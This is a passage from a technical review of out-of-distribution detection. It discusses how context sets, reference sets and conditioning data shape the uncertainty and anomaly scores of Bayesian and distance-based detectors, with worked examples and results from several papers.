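The prior is another suspect. Context points determine where the prior acts, but the prior determines what it does there. Suppose a network gives a context image a score of 6 for trousers, with variance 1, and the prior for that score has mean 0. The KL divergence then depends heavily on the prior variance:

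| Prior variance | Penalty from the high score | Penalty from the wrong variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.81 | 1.99 |

With a prior variance of 1, training lowers the trousers score, and the class probabilities become more equal. But a score of 6 is within the usual range of a prior with variance 100, so training then mostly pushes towards a larger variance instead. A larger variance would also make the network uncertain, because different functions drawn from q would favour different classes. But q must be flexible enough to have a large variance on handwriting and a small one on clothing. Otherwise, the network may stay confident about the context image, however well the designer chose it.

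On the clothing models, KMNIST improved detection for all three methods with Gaussian process priors (GFSVI, FVI and FSP-Laplace) but not for TFSVI, which has a prior over weights. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the methods also differ in other ways. On the digit models, FVI did not improve despite its Gaussian process prior.

FVI's problem there may have been that making it uncertain about KMNIST's Japanese characters, which look somewhat like digits, also made it uncertain about the digits. With KMNIST as context, it classified 94.3% of the digits correctly, compared with 98.8% with shuffled pixels. Detection depends on the gap in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and raising the uncertainty of both doesn't widen it. But GFSVI kept an accuracy of 99.1% with the same context set, so KMNIST alone doesn't explain the problem. Cinquin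 and Bamler suspect that FVI underfits the data.

Differences in context data can also make methods harder to compare. In experiments on tabular data, Cinquin and Bamler gave GFSVI 500 context points drawn uniformly, but for FVI they used its original mix of 50 uniform points and 450 training examples. On a table of Boston house prices, GFSVI then separated familiar from unfamiliar rows with an accuracy of 0.893, and FVI with 0.594. Some of that gap may be due to the context points, but they can't explain all of it, because TFSVI also used 500 uniform points and scored 0.705.

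### Must context data resemble the anomalies?

KMNIST may have worked well for the clothing models because it resembles the digits used to test them. Both datasets show handwritten characters as light strokes on a black background, in images of the same size. Rudner and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Compared with monochrome context, KMNIST eliminated about 95% of the errors on handwritten digits but only 45% of those on printed letters.

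But the digit models also improved, even though their anomalies were images of clothes. Using KMNIST instead of noise as context data cut the error rate from 7.9% to 2.0% for GFSVI and from 10.5% to 2.3% for FSP-Laplace. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, which resemble the training digits but look nothing like coats and boots. The context data also resembled the training data in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which used photographs of animals and objects as context and house numbers as anomalies. So context data can help a great deal without resembling the anomalies.

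The gain may still be larger when the context data resemble the anomalies. GFSVI's error rate fell by a factor of about 50 on the clothing models but only 4 on the digit models. For FSP-Laplace, the factors were about 34 and 5. However, the two kinds of model differ in their training data as well as their anomalies, and the clothing models had more errors to begin with.

Another possibility is that context images need to contain the features that the network uses to recognise real pictures. Noise has no outlines or strokes, so a network could become uncertain about it by adjusting weights that hardly affect anything else, leaving its confidence about real pictures unchanged. KMNIST has both features, so training on it probably changes weights that also affect the output for a boot. This would explain the gains on both the digit models and CIFAR-10.

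The context data's closeness to the training data might matter too. A network that has learned to be uncertain about characters that closely resemble digits has a fairly tight boundary around the digits, so an image of a boot is likely to fall outside it.

We can't tell from these experiments which explanation is right, because each training set had only one context set of real images. Replacing noise with KMNIST adds outlines, brings the context closer to handwriting and changes its distance from the training data at the same time. Overlap with the training images doesn't explain the improvement, since the shuffled-pixel sets contained none of them and KMNIST still reduced GFSVI's error rate on the clothing models from 13.3% to 0.3%. The number of context points doesn't explain it either, since Cinquin and Bamler used 25 per step for the synthetic sets and only 20 for KMNIST.

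A more informative experiment would keep clothing as the training data and digits as the anomalies, and compare several sets of real images as context: printed letters, greyscale faces, photographs of gravel, and garments from another shop's catalogue. If the gain comes from resemblance to the anomalies, the letters should do best. If any picture with outlines is enough, the sets should perform about equally well. If closeness to the training data matters most, the other garments should do best, though they might also make the network uncertain about ordinary clothing.

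Both later papers also took KMNIST from Rudner and colleagues rather than choosing it blind, and they tested it on the same pairing of clothing and digits. Their results confirm that KMNIST works on this benchmark with some other methods, but they are weaker evidence of how well a designer would do when picking a context set without knowing what the anomalies would be.

### Eye scans from another country

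Rudner and colleagues also tried their method on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can damage sight. The network had to decide from a scan of the retina whether a case was moderate or worse. They trained it on scans of patients in the United States and tested it on scans from India, where clinics had used cheaper but more modern devices.

In this test, the scans the network is most uncertain about go to a doctor, and only its diagnoses of the remaining scans count. The table shows how well the network ranked sick eyes above healthy ones in those remaining scans, as an area under the curve in per cent. The same kind of measure was used earlier for unfamiliar and familiar images. MC dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off.

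| Method (Indian scans) | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-space method | 94.1 | 90.6 | 77.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| MC dropout | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary network | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |

If a network is most uncertain about the scans it is most likely to get wrong, referring those scans to doctors should improve its score on the rest. With the function-space method, the score fell by 17 points. The drop may exaggerate the problem, because referral also changes the mix of sick and healthy eyes, and the share of correct diagnoses rose slightly, from 87.6% to 89.8%. But mean-field variational inference did better on accuracy too, reaching 92.7% when doctors took 70% of the scans. Ensembles of three networks showed a similar pattern. The function-space ensemble had the highest score without referral, 94.6, but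 fell to 74.1 at the highest referral rate, where the mean-field ensemble scored 94.2. Rudner and colleagues write in their discussion that only MC dropout outperformed their method, which doesn't match these figures.

The paper doesn't name the context set for this experiment. Its usual context data for image tasks is the monochrome distribution, so the network probably trained on plain-coloured squares. On CIFAR-10, such squares brought no measurable benefit over ordinary training, and they have little in common with retina photographs from an unfamiliar camera. Unlabelled retina scans from other clinics would have been a more natural choice, but without a run that used them, we can't tell whether the context data caused the poor result or the method would have struggled anyway.

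### Larger and newer models

The largest network in any of the direct comparisons was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights. None of the three papers varies the context distribution for a large pretrained model, and it isn't obvious how the results would differ. A pretrained network already has features for many kinds of images, so a context set might affect its uncertainty on a wider range of images. It might also separate unfamiliar images well enough without context data that the choice of context set would matter less.

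The closest recent evidence comes from *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, the 2026 study of vision-language models, in which matching data had an advantage. The study used those data to fit a surrogate, not to push the main model towards a prior, so it doesn't estimate how much a context set would change a large model's detection of unfamiliar inputs.

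## How do distance-based detectors depend on their reference set?

Context data affect a network during training, whereas a distance-based detector uses its reference set afterwards. Replacing the reference set therefore requires no retraining, but can change every score.

The detectors below compare images by their features, the numbers that a network computes in one of its last layers, rather than by their raw pixels. Two photographs of the same coat can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar features.

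### Three scores

The Mahalanobis detector models the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. From the reference set it takes the mean μₖ of each class k and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely features spread around their class means in every direction. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) write the squared distance from an input with features z to class k as

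MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The OOD score is the smallest of these distances. If the classes have variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, an input two units from the nearest mean scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second. All classes share Σ because a class with few examples has too little data to estimate its own matrix reliably. With 768 features, a covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries.

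Ren and colleagues found that this score often fails on near-OOD inputs. When they tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on images from CIFAR-10, the two sets differed mainly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions both sets had similar distances, but these made up much of the total and drowned out the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis score therefore subtracts a distance to all the data pooled:

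RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

Here MD₀ uses the mean and covariance of the whole reference set, ignoring class labels. In a direction where every class has the same mean, the spread around the class means equals the spread of the pooled data, so that direction contributes equally to both distances and the subtraction cancels it. The correction raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%, but it doesn't always help. With a large pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain score reached 94.4% and the relative score 93.1%.

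The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1, store all the reference vectors and measure the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest stored vector:

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

| Score | What it takes from the reference set | Needs class labels? |
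|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | A mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix | Yes |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance matrix | Yes |
| Nearest neighbour | Every feature vector | No |

Sun and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average over five sets of unfamiliar images, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 29% and the Mahalanobis detector 38%. But the Mahalanobis detector was better on three of the five sets, including house numbers, where it missed 9% and the nearest-neighbour detector 28%. Its average was worse because it missed 68% and 84% of the images in two sets of scenes, where the nearest-neighbour detector missed 19% and 48%. A designer who hasn't seen the anomalies can't know which detector will miss fewer of them.

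### A small sample or the wrong population

A reference set may be too small, which causes sampling error. It may also represent the wrong population, because it leaves out a legitimate group or includes inputs that don't belong. Collecting more data in the same way reduces sampling error but doesn't fix the second problem.

Suppose a detector uses one feature, roughly the thickness of a garment, and flags any input more than 0.5 from its nearest reference point. The reference set consists of T-shirts at 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The table shows the distance from two new inputs to their nearest reference points, first with this set and then with two additions to it.

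| Reference set | Winter coat at 5.1 | Handwritten digit at 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts only | 3.6 (flagged) | 6.6 (flagged) |
| T-shirts, and coats at 5.0 and 5.3 | 0.1 (accepted) | 2.8 (flagged) |
| T-shirts, coats and a stray digit at 8.0 | 0.1 (accepted) | 0.1 (accepted) |

Leaving coats out of the reference set causes a false alarm, and adding ten thousand more T-shirts wouldn't prevent it. The stray digit causes a miss. Using the second-nearest neighbour would fix the miss, since the second-nearest point to the new digit is a coat 2.8 away. The new coat would still pass because the set contains two coats, but with only one, the detector would flag it again. The number k controls how many examples a group needs before it counts as normal. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so having 30 images of a legitimate group in the reference set would do little to stop the detector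 from flagging new images from that group.

Contamination affects a Mahalanobis detector differently, by distorting the covariance matrix. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, but 1% of the reference points are strays with a value of 10 on the first feature. The variance of that feature rises to 1.98. An anomaly with a value of 4 on the first feature now scores 7.7 instead of 16, while one with a value of 4 on the second feature still scores 16. The detector has become less sensitive in the direction of the strays, even to anomalies that don't otherwise resemble them. Because all classes share the matrix, strays in one class also weaken detection around the others.

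Radar images provide a real case of a missing group. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy random noise added, because the noise helped them cope with real images. Their reference set contained the same kind of noisy images. They tested the nearest-neighbour score on features from four of the trained networks, using k = 1 and a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal inputs.

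| Test images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New noisy simulated images | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |

The detector flagged many more of the clean simulated images than of the real images, even though the networks classified the clean images well and made more mistakes on the real ones. Among the clean images, flags were only weakly related to accuracy. One network correctly classified 98.2% of the flagged images and 98.9% of the others. Flags were more informative among the real images, where the same network correctly classified 52% of the flagged images and 76% of the others.

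Whether the flags on clean images count as false alarms depends on the detector's purpose. Clean images differ from the noisy training data, so flagging them is correct if the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs. If the aim is to find unreliable predictions, the clean images belong in the reference set. Rainey and colleagues didn't test adding them.

### How much would another sample change the score?

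Lee and Kang measured the sampling error directly, using a simple score that resembles relative Mahalanobis but needs no covariance matrix. The score is the ordinary distance from an input to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty if the input is unusually close to the mean of all the data.

Collecting hundreds of new reference sets would be impractical, so they used the bootstrap, a standard method that imitates new samples by resampling an existing one. For a class with 400 reference points, they drew 400 points at random from those same 400 with replacement, so some points appeared several times and others not at all. After doing this for every class, they recomputed the means and the score of each test input. They repeated the process 200 times and defined an input's verdict instability, T, as the standard deviation of its score across the resamples.

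They also derived a formula that predicts T from the original reference set alone. For an input that doesn't trigger the penalty, it is

T ≈ σₜ(u) / √n_c

where c is the class with the nearest mean and n_c is its number of reference points. The direction u points from the class mean to the input, and σₜ(u) is the standard deviation of the class's features along that direction.

Resampling changes the distance noticeably only when it moves the class mean towards or away from the input. Suppose an input is 10 units from the mean. Moving the mean 0.1 towards the input reduces the distance to 9.9, while moving it 0.1 sideways changes the distance to only 10.0005. The mean of n_c points varies √n_c times less than a single point does, which gives the denominator. For inputs that trigger the penalty, the full formula adds the penalty's variance under the square root.

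Lee and Kang tested the formula on features from a pretrained image network. R² is the share of the variation in measured instability that the formula accounts for.

| Dataset | Classes | Reference points per class | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 400 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 400 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 400 | 0.91 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 3 | 769 to 4,693 | 0.97 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 7 | 80 to 4,693 | 0.92 |

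This is a close fit for a formula with no parameters fitted to the measured instability. The predicted sizes were also about right, with the median ratio of measured to predicted instability between 0.95 and 1.01. Part of the remaining error comes from resamples in which a different class mean becomes the nearest. Correcting the formula for this raises R² on CIFAR-100 to 0.92.

### Why class counts matter

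When every class has 400 reference points, n_c is the same for every input, so it can't explain differences between them. The skin-lesion images are more informative because their class sizes vary widely, from 80 reference points for the rarest condition to 4,693 for the most common in the seven-class version. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count in the formula with the average count and changed nothing else, R² fell from 0.923 to 0.276.

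Rare lesions might also look different from common ones, so the skin data alone can't prove that the count is responsible. Lee and Kang therefore randomly assigned unequal numbers of reference points to ImageNet classes. At about the same imbalance, ignoring the counts cut R² from 0.776 to 0.261. They also computed the instability of the same classes with 400 and with 50 points. The formula predicts a 2.83-fold increase with 50 points, and the median increase was 2.73-fold. The formula becomes less accurate for classes with fewer than about 30 points.

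Instability can be turned into the probability that a resample reverses the verdict. If scores vary across resamples in a bell curve, that probability is

Φ(−|s − t| / T)

where s is the score, t is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Suppose σₜ(u) = 1 and the score is 0.1 from the threshold.

| Reference points in the class | Instability T | Chance that the verdict flips |
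|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.112 | 19% |
| 1,001 (the average over the seven lesion classes) | 0.032 | 0.08% |
| 4,693 | 0.015 | practically zero |

In the middle row, a hospital that ignored the count for each class and judged its reference set by the average class size would expect fewer than one in a thousand such verdicts to flip, but nearly one in five would flip for the rarest lesion. Reducing that rate to 2.5% would take about 380 reference points for the rare class. The calculation treats the threshold as fixed, but designers usually estimate it from data too, so real verdicts may be somewhat less stable.

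### High scores and stable verdicts

Inputs with higher OOD scores tended to have more stable verdicts under most of the scores that Lee and Kang tested. They compared 11 common scores with verdict instability on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and nine tended to fall as instability rose. These included the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores and all five scores based on a classifier's outputs. The correlations were mostly modest, ranging from −0.18 to −0.48 on CIFAR-100.

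The explanation is that features of a class spread widely in a few directions and very little in most others. Familiar inputs differ from the class mean mostly in the wide directions. Unfamiliar inputs differ in many directions, most of them narrow, so σₜ(u) is smaller for these inputs. When Lee and Kang compared only inputs similarly aligned with the widest directions, the link between distance and spread largely disappeared. The two exceptions among the 11 scores both measure how the reference data are spread around an input.

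Lee and Kang then simulated a system that abstains on the inputs with the highest scores, for example by passing them to a person. They lowered the share of inputs that the system kept from 100% to 50% and averaged the instability of the kept inputs over all those shares. The table compares this average with the result of abstaining at random. A positive number means that the system kept inputs with less stable scores than random abstention did.

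| Score used for abstaining | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Skin lesions (3 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |
| Energy (from the raw class scores) | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Low probability for the top class | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Local intrinsic dimension | −5.6% | −6.8% | −19.7% |
| Spread of distances to neighbours | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |

Abstaining by Mahalanobis score was worse than abstaining at random on all three datasets. The two scores based on classifier outputs were worse than random on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but better on skin lesions, because a classifier's outputs partly reflect how common each class is and so correlate with n_c.

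These results concern only the stability of scores, so they don't show that a Mahalanobis detector is worse than chance at finding anomalies. Even an unstable score gives a stable verdict if it is far from the threshold, and the experiment didn't count how many verdicts flipped. Stability also differs from accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a summary measure of classification errors was 0.059 with random abstention. Abstaining when the top class had a low probability cut it to 0.019, while abstaining based on the spread of neighbour distances raised it to 0.076. A designer has to decide which kind of failure the abstentions should prevent.

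Lee and Kang also compared all 11 scores with the instability of their own simple score instead of resampling each detector separately. A full Mahalanobis detector re-estimates its covariance matrix with every new reference set, which adds another source of variation. A nearest-neighbour detector depends on a few individual points rather than on averages, so the formula with √n_c may not apply to it.

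### What resampling cannot reveal

The clothing example shows how resampling can detect thin coverage but not missing coverage. Suppose the reference set contains many T-shirts and a single coat, and k = 1. A bootstrap resample leaves out any given point about 37% of the time, so the detector flags a new coat in about 37% of resamples. This variation shows the designer that the result depends on very little data. If the set contains no coats, every resample contains only T-shirts, and the detector wrongly flags the new coat every time. Because the result never varies, resampling doesn't reveal the error.

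The same thing happens when the reference set is contaminated. A single stray digit is missing from 37% of resamples, so the detector's decisions on new digits look unstable. With ten stray digits close together, nearly every resample contains at least one, and the detector almost always accepts new digits.

The bootstrap draws only from the points the designer already has. It can estimate how much the scores would vary across sets collected in the same way, but not what a different collection method would have found. The same limitation applies to a trusted set for a language model. Checking for a missing group requires information from outside the set, such as a list of the products the shop sells in winter.

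### The same reference images in different networks

A distance-based detector uses only the features of its reference images, and these features depend on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) used ImageNet training images as the reference set for 12 pretrained networks and tested each on the same five sets of unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis detector missed 25% to 46% of unfamiliar images, depending on the network.

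Higher classification accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection either. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compare Mahalanobis detectors on two networks using the same unfamiliar images. The detector missed 58% of them on a network with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy, but only 31% on a network with 84.5% accuracy. They traced the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied much more in the first network than they would if every class were Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Inputs with short feature vectors got low OOD scores whether they were familiar or not. Plain single-colour images often have short feature vectors, which helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors can miss them.

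To remedy this, Müller and Hein scale all feature vectors to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance matrix, as Sun and colleagues do for nearest neighbours. Müller and Hein report consistent improvements across 44 networks. Janiak and colleagues found a smaller, less consistent benefit. Scaling helped 10 of their 12 networks but raised the miss rate of the other two by about three percentage points.

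Janiak and colleagues instead divide each vector by its length raised to a power β. With β = 0 the features stay as they are, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. To choose β without OOD examples, they multiply two properties of the familiar data, compute this product for a range of β values, and pick a turning point of the curve. The two properties are the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which features vary around a typical point, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. This method's average miss rate was 35.3%, compared with 37.2% for unscaled features and 36.0% for features of length 1. The choice of network made a far bigger difference than the choice of β.

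When the features of each class cluster more tightly, σₜ(u) is smaller, so by Lee and Kang's formula the scores should be more stable, but detection doesn't necessarily improve. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a training term that pulls the features of each class towards their mean. Classification accuracy improved, but the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. This is a small drop in a single study on CIFAR-10, and Ray also trained the final part of the detector on house numbers, which were one of the test anomalies.

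Sun and colleagues got the opposite result with a training method that pulls images of the same class together and also pushes different classes apart. It reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's average miss rate on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Compact classes may help only if they leave enough space between them for anomalies.

### Reference data from a new field

A designer can pass reference images through a large pretrained network to define what is normal for a task the network never trained on. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) point out a problem with using a Mahalanobis detector this way. Images from a specialised field may use only a small part of what the network can represent, so their features hardly vary in many directions. The detector divides squared deviations by these tiny variances. If a feature has a variance of 0.0001, an accidental deviation of 0.05 adds 25 to the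 score, compared with 0.0025 if the variance were 1.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu keep only the directions with the most variance within classes, enough to account for 95% or 99% of that variance. They choose between the two percentages using a fixed rule based on the reference data, so the method needs no OOD examples. They tested it with three networks on four datasets, including microscope images of breast cancer cells. The method beat both the ordinary Mahalanobis score and plain distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

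Whether discarding narrow directions helps, however, depends on the type of anomaly. Discarding them is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that the widest directions separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. But Janiak and colleagues found a network for which the narrow directions contributed most to detection, and Lee and Kang's results suggest that unfamiliar inputs often stand out in such directions. Reference data can show that a direction hardly varies among normal inputs, but not whether a deviation in that direction will be noise or the only sign of an anomaly.

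### Size and upkeep

The number of reference points a detector needs depends on what it estimates. For a score that uses only means, Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 experiments found that increasing the reference set from 25 to 400 points per class reduced average instability from 0.91 to 0.26. This is a 3.5-fold reduction, compared with the fourfold reduction predicted by the square-root rule.

A covariance matrix needs much more data. Suppose the features follow a single 768-dimensional Gaussian. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the reference points themselves is always 768, because the detector fitted its matrix to them. The expected squared distance of a new in-distribution input is 768(n + 1)/(n − 770), where n is the number of reference points.

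| Reference points | Average score of reference points | Expected score of a new normal input |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 3,342 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 832 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 774 |

With 1,000 points, a threshold based on the reference points' own scores would flag almost every new input, including normal ones, as *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-Dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022) shows on simulated data. Setting the threshold on separate normal data restores the intended false-alarm rate but doesn't make the matrix estimate more accurate. In the same simulations, estimation error made near-OOD inputs indistinguishable from normal ones, and with a small sample, anomalies had to be farther away to be detected.

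A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need a covariance matrix, but it has to store every point. For ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images and 768 features, that means about 980 million numbers, compared with about 1.4 million for a Mahalanobis detector. Search speed is less of a problem, since Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, see upkeep as the main difficulty, because someone has to update the searchable index of stored features whenever the definition of normal changes.

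A proposed compact alternative divides the reference points of each class into clusters and records only the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. The simplest version of the score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside these ranges, using the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class. To add a new normal input to a cluster, the designer only has to widen any ranges that don't yet include its values.

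Removing an input is harder in a range-based detector. In a nearest-neighbour detector, the designer can delete the stray digit from the index, but in a range-based detector, the digit may have set the upper limit of a range, and finding the correct limit again requires the original data. A single extreme value can also stretch a range. If the stray digit at 8.0 ended up in the same cluster as the T-shirts, the range would run from 1.0 to 8.0 and include every coat.

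Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest that designers can leave out reference points that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. This may remove stray digits, but it can also remove the few winter coats in a set made up mostly of T-shirts, since a network trained on few coats is likely to classify them with low confidence. The cleaning would then prevent some misses but cause more false alarms on coats. Someone has to look at the rejected points to tell strays from rare but legitimate examples.

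## How do variance-based detectors depend on the data they are conditioned on?

A variance-based detector flags an input when the model's epistemic variance there is high. This variance measures how much the functions that still fit the training data differ at that input. The detector usually has no separate reference set, because conditioning the prior on the training data determines where the variance is low.

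### The posterior variance

For a Gaussian process, the variance after conditioning has an exact formula:

variance at x = k(x,x) − k(x,X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X,x)

X is the list of training inputs, K contains the kernel values between them, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance at x, and the rest is how much the training data reduce it.

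With the kernel used so far and one noise-free observation at 0, the formula for the variance at x reduces to 1 − exp(−x²/ℓ²), which depends only on the ratio of the distance |x| to the length-scale ℓ.

| Distance from the observation | Variance with ℓ = 1 | Variance with ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 3 | almost 1 | 0.63 |
| 6 | almost 1 | 0.98 |

Suppose again that all the clothing is at 0 and the handwritten 7 is at 3. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 flags the 7 if ℓ = 1 and misses it if ℓ = 3, although the training data are the same.

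The formula contains the training inputs but not their labels, so with a fixed kernel and noise level, mislabelling every garment would leave the variance unchanged. In practice the labels matter indirectly, because users typically choose the length-scale and noise level that make the observed labels most probable (Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet, 2025, *Taking the GP Out of the Loop*). If the labels change slowly across the clothing, this procedure tends to select a long length-scale, which also lowers the variance at the 7. But the clothing data can't show whether the function still changes slowly that far away.

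### When exact inference misses unfamiliar inputs

The kernel above suits detection because it allows infinitely many functions that agree at the training inputs and differ elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning's thought experiment is the opposite case, because it has only two hypotheses and the data soon rule one out. They mainly ask which case a neural network resembles.

A Gaussian process can detect out-of-distribution inputs because its variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. The variance at a new input equals the prior variance minus a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and the training inputs. This sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps to estimate how common each kind of input is. The argument requires a prior variance that is the same everywhere and a kernel that falls with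 distance.

D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, whose posterior can be computed exactly, to rule out errors from approximate inference. They found that the kernel of a standard ReLU network, whose hidden units set negative inputs to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, meets neither condition.

Variance-based detectors can miss inputs far from the training data. For example, a ReLU network with a single input and no bias terms computes a straight line through the origin for positive inputs, so f(x) = x·f(1). A single noise-free observation at x = 1 determines this whole line, so the variance is zero at x = 1,000 as well as at x = 1. Bias terms make the effect less extreme, but the prior variance still grows with distance from the origin, regardless of where the training data lie.

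In D'Angelo and Henning's experiment, the training data formed two clusters in a plane. The ReLU network's uncertainty didn't follow the clusters. A network with cosine units behaved much like the GP with the kernel above. A network whose hidden units each respond to inputs near a chosen centre also did well close to the data, but its uncertainty fell towards the edges of the plane. The centres were concentrated around the origin, so the prior already allowed little variation far from it. A detector using this network could miss an anomaly because it is too far from the origin.

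D'Angelo and Henning got similar results with networks of ordinary width, sampling the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that closely approximates the exact posterior. The prior over the weights also mattered, since the same network fitted the data well under two different priors but gave very different uncertainty away from the data.

D'Angelo and Henning also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to tell images of two digits apart. The in-distribution digit with the highest uncertainty had much higher uncertainty than the FashionMNIST image with the lowest. The two groups' uncertainties therefore overlap, but this comparison of extremes doesn't show how often a detector would confuse the groups.

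Choosing a prior that predicts well can make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning compared the usual kernel with a periodic one on data with a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, and made the observed data more probable, so a designer using either criterion would pick it. But if the pattern repeats every 3 units, a noise-free observation at 0 also removes all uncertainty at 3, 6 and 300. A variance-based detector would therefore miss an input at 300, even though it is far outside the training distribution. The low uncertainty there is still justified if the pattern continues that far.

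A designer could instead train a network to imitate a prior that is better for detection. This works only on the inputs where the designer enforces the prior, so detection still depends on the choice of context points.

### Laplace approximations and ensembles

A common shortcut is to keep most of a trained network fixed and apply the Laplace approximation only to its last layer. For regression, the variance at x is then

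φ(x)ᵀ(τI + Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/vᵢ)⁻¹φ(x)

where φ(x) contains the features of x, τ is the precision of the prior on each weight, and vᵢ is the noise variance at training input xᵢ. Each training example lowers the variance in the direction of its own features.

Suppose each input has two features, all N training examples have the features (1, 0), and τ and the noise variance are both 1. An input with features (a, b) then has variance a²/(N + 1) + b². With 99 training examples, an input with features (1, 2) has a variance of 4.01. But any image with features (1, 0) has a variance of 0.01, even if it shows something that isn't in the training data.

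Such overlaps happen in real networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537 on the dogs. A last-layer Laplace approximation uses the same features, so it can't recover the missing distinction either.

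One remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and helps the features preserve distances between inputs. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, using tasks for which they could calculate the correct uncertainty. Spectral normalisation raised the correlation between the Laplace estimates and the correct values by 0.10, compared with 0.05 for strong weight decay, a more conventional way of constraining a network.

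Spectral normalisation made no difference to deep ensembles. Fitting the training data makes the networks' predictions similar at familiar inputs. Elsewhere, they disagree only if their different starting weights lead them to extrapolate differently. In the example of the ReLU network without bias terms, every network that fits the observation at 1 makes the same prediction at 1,000, so adding more networks to the ensemble wouldn't produce any disagreement there.

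### Conditioning on substitute data

Sometimes the training data are unavailable, as with most large language models. A designer who wants a Laplace approximation must then calculate the covariance of the weights from other data. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) show what can go wrong in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. They approximate the epistemic variance of a predicted probability by

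gᵀΣg

where g lists how much the probability changes per unit change in each weight, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1. Ten of its training examples depend on the first weight and ten on the second, and each example adds 1 to the precision of its weight. Both weights then have a variance of 1/11, or 0.09. If the designer instead calculates the variances from 20 substitute examples that all depend on the first weight, the results are 0.05 and 1. The model then appears too certain about inputs that depend on the first weight and far too uncertain about inputs that depend on the second, including half of its own training data.

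Grünefeld and colleagues found this pattern in a language model they trained to sort posts from 20 online newsgroups. They calculated the covariance from posts on one subject area at a time and compared the resulting uncertainty with that from posts on all areas. The table gives the ratio of the two, scaled so that each covariance estimate has an average of 1 across the four areas.

| Data used for the covariance | Ratio on the same subject area | Highest ratio on another area |
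|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.66 | 1.46 |
| Computing | 0.28 | 1.88 |
| Recreation | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| Politics and religion | 0.32 | 1.88 |

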